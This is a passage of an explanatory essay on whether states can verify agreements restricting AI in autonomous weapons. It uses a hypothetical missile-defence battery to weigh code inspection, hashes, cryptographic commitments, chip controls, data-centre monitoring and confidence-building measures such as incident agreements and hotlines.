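If the battery's owner and its nervous neighbour want to settle their doubts through an agreement, they first have to decide what to restrict. Most existing and proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons apply to both hard-coded and learned systems, so inspectors may not need to tell the two apart.

### Which restrictions depend on learning

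American policy mostly ignores the difference between hard-coded and learned systems. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers a missile battery in automatic mode, whether its decision rules were hand-written or learned. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the wording has hardly changed since 2012.

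The kind of software can matter later in the directive. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. If a contractor later gives an approved weapon substantially different algorithms, the officials may have to review it again, and replacing written rules with a trained model would probably count as such a change. But weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need this review, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Many air-defence batteries would qualify for this exemption, so the US Army could probably put a trained model in one without the three officials' approval.

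In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* uses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, to show how hard the present categories are to apply. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator decides whether it strikes. Whether the drone is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its owner's orders, which a foreign government can't see.

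China has proposed a definition in which learning does matter. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons in 2018: they carry a lethal payload, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and undergo "evolution", meaning they learn by themselves from their surroundings. In a UN working paper, China (2022) used nearly the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and suggested following the example of the international ban on blinding lasers.

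The legal website Lawfare described China's 2018 definition as very narrow, and it's hard to think of a weapon in service that meets it. A battery in automatic mode doesn't, because its crew can stop it and it doesn't fire at everything. Most trained models wouldn't either, because the definition requires "evolution" and engineers freeze a model's parameters before installing it. Inspectors enforcing the definition would have to find out whether a weapon keeps learning in the field, and they couldn't tell that just from knowing that a computer had fitted its parameters.

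The two neighbours would need to tell hard-coded systems from learned ones only if they chose a narrower restriction, such as "no trained model may order a launch". They might also want to know which kind the other uses for their own planning, because the two kinds fail differently.

### Inspecting part of the software

Inspectors with full access to the battery's code could settle the question, but few armed forces would allow it. Matthew Mittelsteadt's 2021 proposal for CSET would require less access. A weapon's software usually consists of separate subsystems for jobs such as communications, tracking and firing. Inspectors would see only the subsystems that matter to the agreement, which Mittelsteadt calls *verification zones*. The rest, including the operating system, would stay closed in *quarantine zones*, and inspectors would assume that any of these might contain AI.

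Suppose the agreement requires a person to order every launch. The owner lets inspectors read the software that controls the launcher and the software behind the operator's console, but keeps the radar, tracking and identification software closed. The inspectors first check that the launcher's software contains no trained model, then trace every route by which a launch order could reach it. This is easiest if all instructions pass through a *checkpoint*, a short program that accepts launch orders only from the console. The checkpoint could still let the closed tracking software send the target's position while blocking any launch order from it.

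The inspectors can conclude that a person has to give launch orders if those orders can come only from the console, but not if they can also come from a closed subsystem, where AI might give them.

Even after a successful inspection, inspectors wouldn't know whether the identification software was hard-coded or learned. This is a serious gap because the software can mislead the people who control the weapon. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado because the computer had labelled the aircraft a missile. The crew gave the order themselves, so inspectors checking only for human control would have approved the battery's semi-automatic mode.

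Verification zones are a reasonable way to show that a human orders the launch, but a poor way to show that a battery is hard-coded. In an old battery's automatic mode, the launch order comes from software that the owner doesn't want inspected, so inspectors have to treat it as possible AI, even if engineers wrote every line in the 1980s. To prove that the software is hard-coded, the owner would have to let inspectors examine the whole chain from radar to launcher.

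Mittelsteadt admits that few existing weapons could pass such an inspection, because their subsystems are too closely connected and a checkpoint might slow them down. He expects armed forces to make the changes gradually as they build new systems. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for slow compliance, since the United States joined it in 1997 and was still making the required changes in 2021.

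Inspectors could also skip the code and look for specialised AI chips. This would reveal fewer secrets, and Mittelsteadt recommends it as a first pass. He argues that a military spending millions on an autonomous system will want the fastest chips for it. That may be true of a large drone that has to interpret video, but an ordinary processor can run a small model that classifies radar tracks. Finding an AI chip in the battery would therefore justify a closer look, but finding none would prove little.

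### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

The owner could pass the inspection and install different software the next day. Lamberth and Scharre think inspections will remain a weak option until somebody solves this problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters. Suppose a state has 50 batteries and secretly puts a forbidden model in five of them. Inspectors pick ten batteries at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the five is

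$$1-\binom{45}{10}\Big/\binom{50}{10}\approx 69\%$$

A state with a day's warning could reduce those odds to zero by putting the approved software back on all five batteries before the visit and reinstalling the forbidden model afterward. The original odds would be good if the cheating involved missiles, which are hard to move or hide at short notice.

Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, said that verification should detect a serious violation in time for the other side to respond. A yearly visit won't achieve this when new software can be installed in a night, so most proposals involve monitoring the weapon continuously.

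One way to check whether approved software has changed is to use a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, the function turns the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different string, and it is impractical to work backwards from the string to the text. Inspectors could record the hash of the approved software, recalculate it on later visits and compare the two, without keeping a copy of the code. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the weapon that would regularly calculate and transmit the hash.

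A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed. It's convincing only if the device reads the program the battery is running, because a cheat could store the approved version for the device to read and run another. A hash that doesn't match shows only that something has changed, which could be a new model or a corrected spelling mistake in a menu. Lamberth and Scharre worry that an innocent update just before a conflict could set off an alarm and convince other states that the owner was cheating. That is also when the owner would have the most reason to update its software.

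Another proposal relies on *Van Eck radiation*, the faint electromagnetic signals that electronic devices give off as they process code. A sensor could record the normal pattern of the approved software and flag any unfamiliar one, without access to the code. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which this method detected malware more than 99% of the time.

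The false-alarm rate also matters. If inspectors checked 50 batteries once an hour, they would make 1,200 checks a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce more than one false alarm a day. Mittelsteadt notes that ageing circuits, power lines and jamming equipment can alter the signals. Such a sensor seems especially ill-suited to an air-defence battery, where it would have to work near a powerful radar.

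The owner could instead build the approved program into hardware, using memory that nobody can rewrite or a chip that runs only that program. Inspectors would then only have to check that nobody had replaced the part. But the owner couldn't update the program either. That would be unacceptable for a target recogniser, which has to learn what each new enemy drone looks like, but tolerable for a checkpoint that only has to accept launch orders from one console. It is probably most practical to build only the checkpoint into hardware and let the owner change everything else. That would keep a person in charge of the launch, but the neighbour would still know nothing about how the battery identifies aircraft.

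### What an inspection gives away

Inspection can also make the state being inspected less safe. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is an important reason arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of a rival's forces to know that the rival is complying, but it may also learn how to beat those forces.

An inspector would need to see very little of the invented battery with three written rules to find a weakness. Its software never classifies an object as a threat if the object flies slower than 250 metres per second or descends at less than 5 degrees. A rival that learned this could program its cruise missiles to fly at 240 metres per second. In this respect, a quick inspection is riskier for a hard-coded battery than for a learned one, because nobody can read a weakness directly from millions of parameters.

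Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a weapon from permitted technology and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets.

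The battery falls somewhere in between. It is easy to recognize as a weapon, but its hard-coded and learned versions look alike, and the software that distinguishes them may run on the same computer as the radar's most sensitive functions. Fujimoto and Benz think military AI is probably even harder to verify than biological weapons, which states banned in a 1972 treaty that still has no formal verification system. Software is intangible and changes quickly, and its civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

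Cryptography may allow a state to prove that it is complying without showing how its weapons work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how this could work. The state first publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that, like a hash, fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. It later brings the file to a secure facility that both sides have built and checked. A computer there tests whether the file follows the agreed restrictions, and both sides see only the result.

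The neighbours could apply this to records of the battery's engagements. For each launch, the battery would store the radar data, the software's recommendation and whether an operator pressed the button, and the owner would publish only the commitments. The shared facility could later check whether a person had ordered every launch. Marc Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in 2013, and Harack and colleagues say it needs no speculative technology. But the neighbour would have to wait months or years for an answer. A commitment also proves only that nobody has altered the record since the commitment was made, so the neighbour would still need a reason to believe the battery had recorded events accurately.

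Proving that a battery contains one particular approved model would be harder. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware that could do this while keeping the model secret, and their optimistic guess is that engineers could develop it in several years.

Daley warns that even limited reports can give away secrets when a rival combines them with other information. If each of 50 batteries reported daily that its software was unchanged, the neighbour could count how many were working and notice when the owner began preparing for something. The owner might then send less, which would make the neighbour more suspicious and lead it to ask for more. Daley expects better AI to speed up this cycle, because it will help states draw conclusions from scraps of data.

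Political leaders, not engineers, have to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the kind that required inspections.

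### Limits that avoid looking inside

Lamberth and Scharre suggest three kinds of restriction that don't require anyone to read a weapon's software. The table applies each to the battery, using invented limits.

| Restriction | Example for the battery | What the neighbour could check | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | No more than 50 launchers, and interceptors with a range of at most 60 km | The number of launchers, and roughly how far test missiles fly | What software it uses, and whether the automatic mode is on |
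| Limits on behaviour | No firing across the border, and a radio warning before every launch at an aircraft | Where missiles went, and whether pilots heard a warning | What software it uses, and what it would do in a new situation |
| Limits on chips | No specialised AI chips | Some sales and imports of advanced chips | Whether an ordinary processor is running a small trained model |

Physical limits are the easiest to verify. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states that fear swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Several Cold War treaties likewise restricted whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

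The drawback is that states give up harmless weapons along with the ones they fear. This is a serious problem for air defence, because a state would be weakening its protection against bombers to settle a doubt about software. But a neighbour that knew the interceptors couldn't reach beyond 60 kilometres could keep its patrols 70 kilometres away and worry less about what was choosing the targets.

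Two states can agree to limit behaviour without agreeing on what AI is. A missile that crosses the border breaks the agreement whether a threshold or a neural network triggered the launch. But the owner can change the battery's behaviour with an update, and a system that stays within the limits in peacetime may not do so in a war. Rivals also can't observe some uses of AI, such as advising nuclear commanders.

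Accidents can also end agreements that restrict weapons. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states find it harder to keep a restriction that they can break by accident. An automatic air-defence battery could similarly end an agreement if a software fault made it fire at an airliner, and the neighbouring state might not believe it was a fault.

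Chip controls are more promising for the largest AI models, which developers train on thousands of advanced chips. But running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and copies spread easily. Developers released open equivalents of the models GPT-3 and DALL·E 14 and 15 months after the originals, and somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA model onto an internet forum.

Training also takes less computation over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on the ImageNet pictures halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. Those 12 halvings reduced it by a factor of about 4,000. A single chip can already train a basic image classifier in hours, so the neighbour would learn almost nothing about the battery from chip controls.

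### Why data centres are easier to check than batteries

Researchers are more optimistic about verifying limits on the largest AI systems than on AI-enabled weapons. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify detailed restrictions on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. They reached their conclusion about data centres despite pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will learn to spread one model's training across many small sites.

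In one of their schemes, monitoring devices on a data centre's network cables produce commitments to all the data that passes through. The operator later supplies the actual data to a neutral data centre, where computers check that it matches the commitments and follows the restrictions. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build the devices in as little as several months, because the devices don't need the most advanced chips. But they say the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are still unclear. Another scheme relies on security features that some AI chips already have.

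The March 2026 *Summary* from MIRI, an institute that favours halting the development of the most powerful AI, says inspectors could count chips and install cameras in data centres almost immediately. They could also repeat a sample of a data centre's computations on equipment that both sides trust. Large training runs are recognisable because thousands of chips have to exchange data very quickly, and limiting the speed of those connections would make such runs harder. MIRI cautions that a determined state could probably defeat the security of today's chips.

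Daley thinks it makes sense to monitor large training runs for now, since they need chips, power and coordination and leave evidence before the model is finished. He doubts that a fixed threshold would stay useful for long, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training. He is less sure that governments would accept the monitoring, which could show a rival how quickly they can mobilise computing power.

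These methods don't work well for a missile battery. They are designed to detect very large amounts of computation, and MIRI notes that most ordinary processors are currently too weak to need monitoring. An engineer could train the battery's model on equipment that no inspector would visit. A large training run can also take months, which gives inspectors time to object, but a military could install a finished model in every battery overnight.

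A data centre also stays in one place and has a permanent network connection, whereas an air-defence battery moves so that the enemy can't find it, and its crew may keep radio silence. A monitor that reported every hour could give away the battery's position. Harack and colleagues suggest sending reports in daily or weekly batches to protect such information, but the neighbour would then learn of a change days late. They also point out that a rival could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures, so armed forces have more reason to refuse inspection than commercial data centre operators do.

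Fujimoto and Benz still hope that limits on computing power could work for military AI in particular. They hypothesise that the link between more computation and more danger is stronger in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for research to test this. The hypothesis may hold for planning software that uses large language models, but it seems unlikely to hold for target recognisers, since a small model on a cheap processor can already guide a drone to a person.

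### Notifications, hotlines and talks

If the neighbours can't verify the battery's software, they can still try to prevent a misunderstanding about it from starting a war. A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, meant to reduce mistaken fears. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes several that states could use for military AI.

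The most developed idea is an international autonomous incidents agreement. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their warships should behave near each other. The new agreement would set such rules for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles. Horowitz and Scharre point out that other states could see whether a machine was following the rules even if they couldn't see its code. The agreement could also require states to share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents.

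The battery's owner might promise to tell its neighbour before using the automatic mode near the border. If the battery then fired unexpectedly, officers on both sides could talk within minutes. The neighbour would still have to judge whether the explanation was true, but it would not have to assume an attack.

Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that states have a selfish reason to follow. One example is a "shoot-second" rule, under which an autonomous vehicle fires only if somebody fires at it first. If every state adopted the rule and believed the others had, none of the vehicles would start a fight. The rule suits a patrol boat better than a missile-defense battery, which must destroy incoming missiles before they hit.

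The record of similar agreements is mixed. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. Horowitz and Scharre still see the agreements as a sign that the two countries can cooperate on preventing accidents.

Armed forces could also mark autonomous systems with lights, paint or a radio signal. A light that means "automatic mode" is much easier to fake than the missiles a fighter pilot shows another pilot by tipping a wing. The owner of an air-defense battery might leave the light on all the time to scare aircraft away, and pilots would soon learn to ignore it. Even an accurate signal could mislead people if they misunderstood the mode. American officers made this mistake with their own Patriot batteries in 2003, when they ordered the launchers to get ready and one fired.

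States could explain how they test weapons without revealing the results. The United States already encourages other countries to review the legality of new weapons, though it doesn't publish its own reviews. If the battery's owner explained that its tests included friendly aircraft with broken transponders, the neighbour would learn more about the risk of an accident than from hearing that the battery "uses AI". Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a rival that learns to test its weapons better may end up with better weapons. Unofficial talks between experts carry less risk, because nobody there speaks for a government.

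Diplomats have made some progress on general principles. In February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Lamberth and Scharre say that American policy statements of this kind won't constrain other states but may influence their views on how armed forces should use AI.

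Support for more specific commitments seems to be weakening. More than 60 states endorsed the document from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI, while 39 endorsed the one from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's document, only the United States endorsed the 2024 document, and neither endorsed the 2026 one. Just Security links the missing endorsements to the 2026 document's more detailed recommendations. That's plausible, though the change of government in Washington may explain the American decision just as well.

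Talks at the United Nations have also moved slowly. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, and Just Security attributes the failure to reach that goal partly to disagreement over how to define them. China (2025) told a UN meeting on conventional weapons that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law and that China's own approach had been constructive.

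American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before their presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement gave either side a way to check the other's software. In August 2026, Daley described a hypothetical agreement under which the two countries would monitor each other's largest training runs. An agreement on incidents would require less of them, because neither side would have to show the other any code. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.
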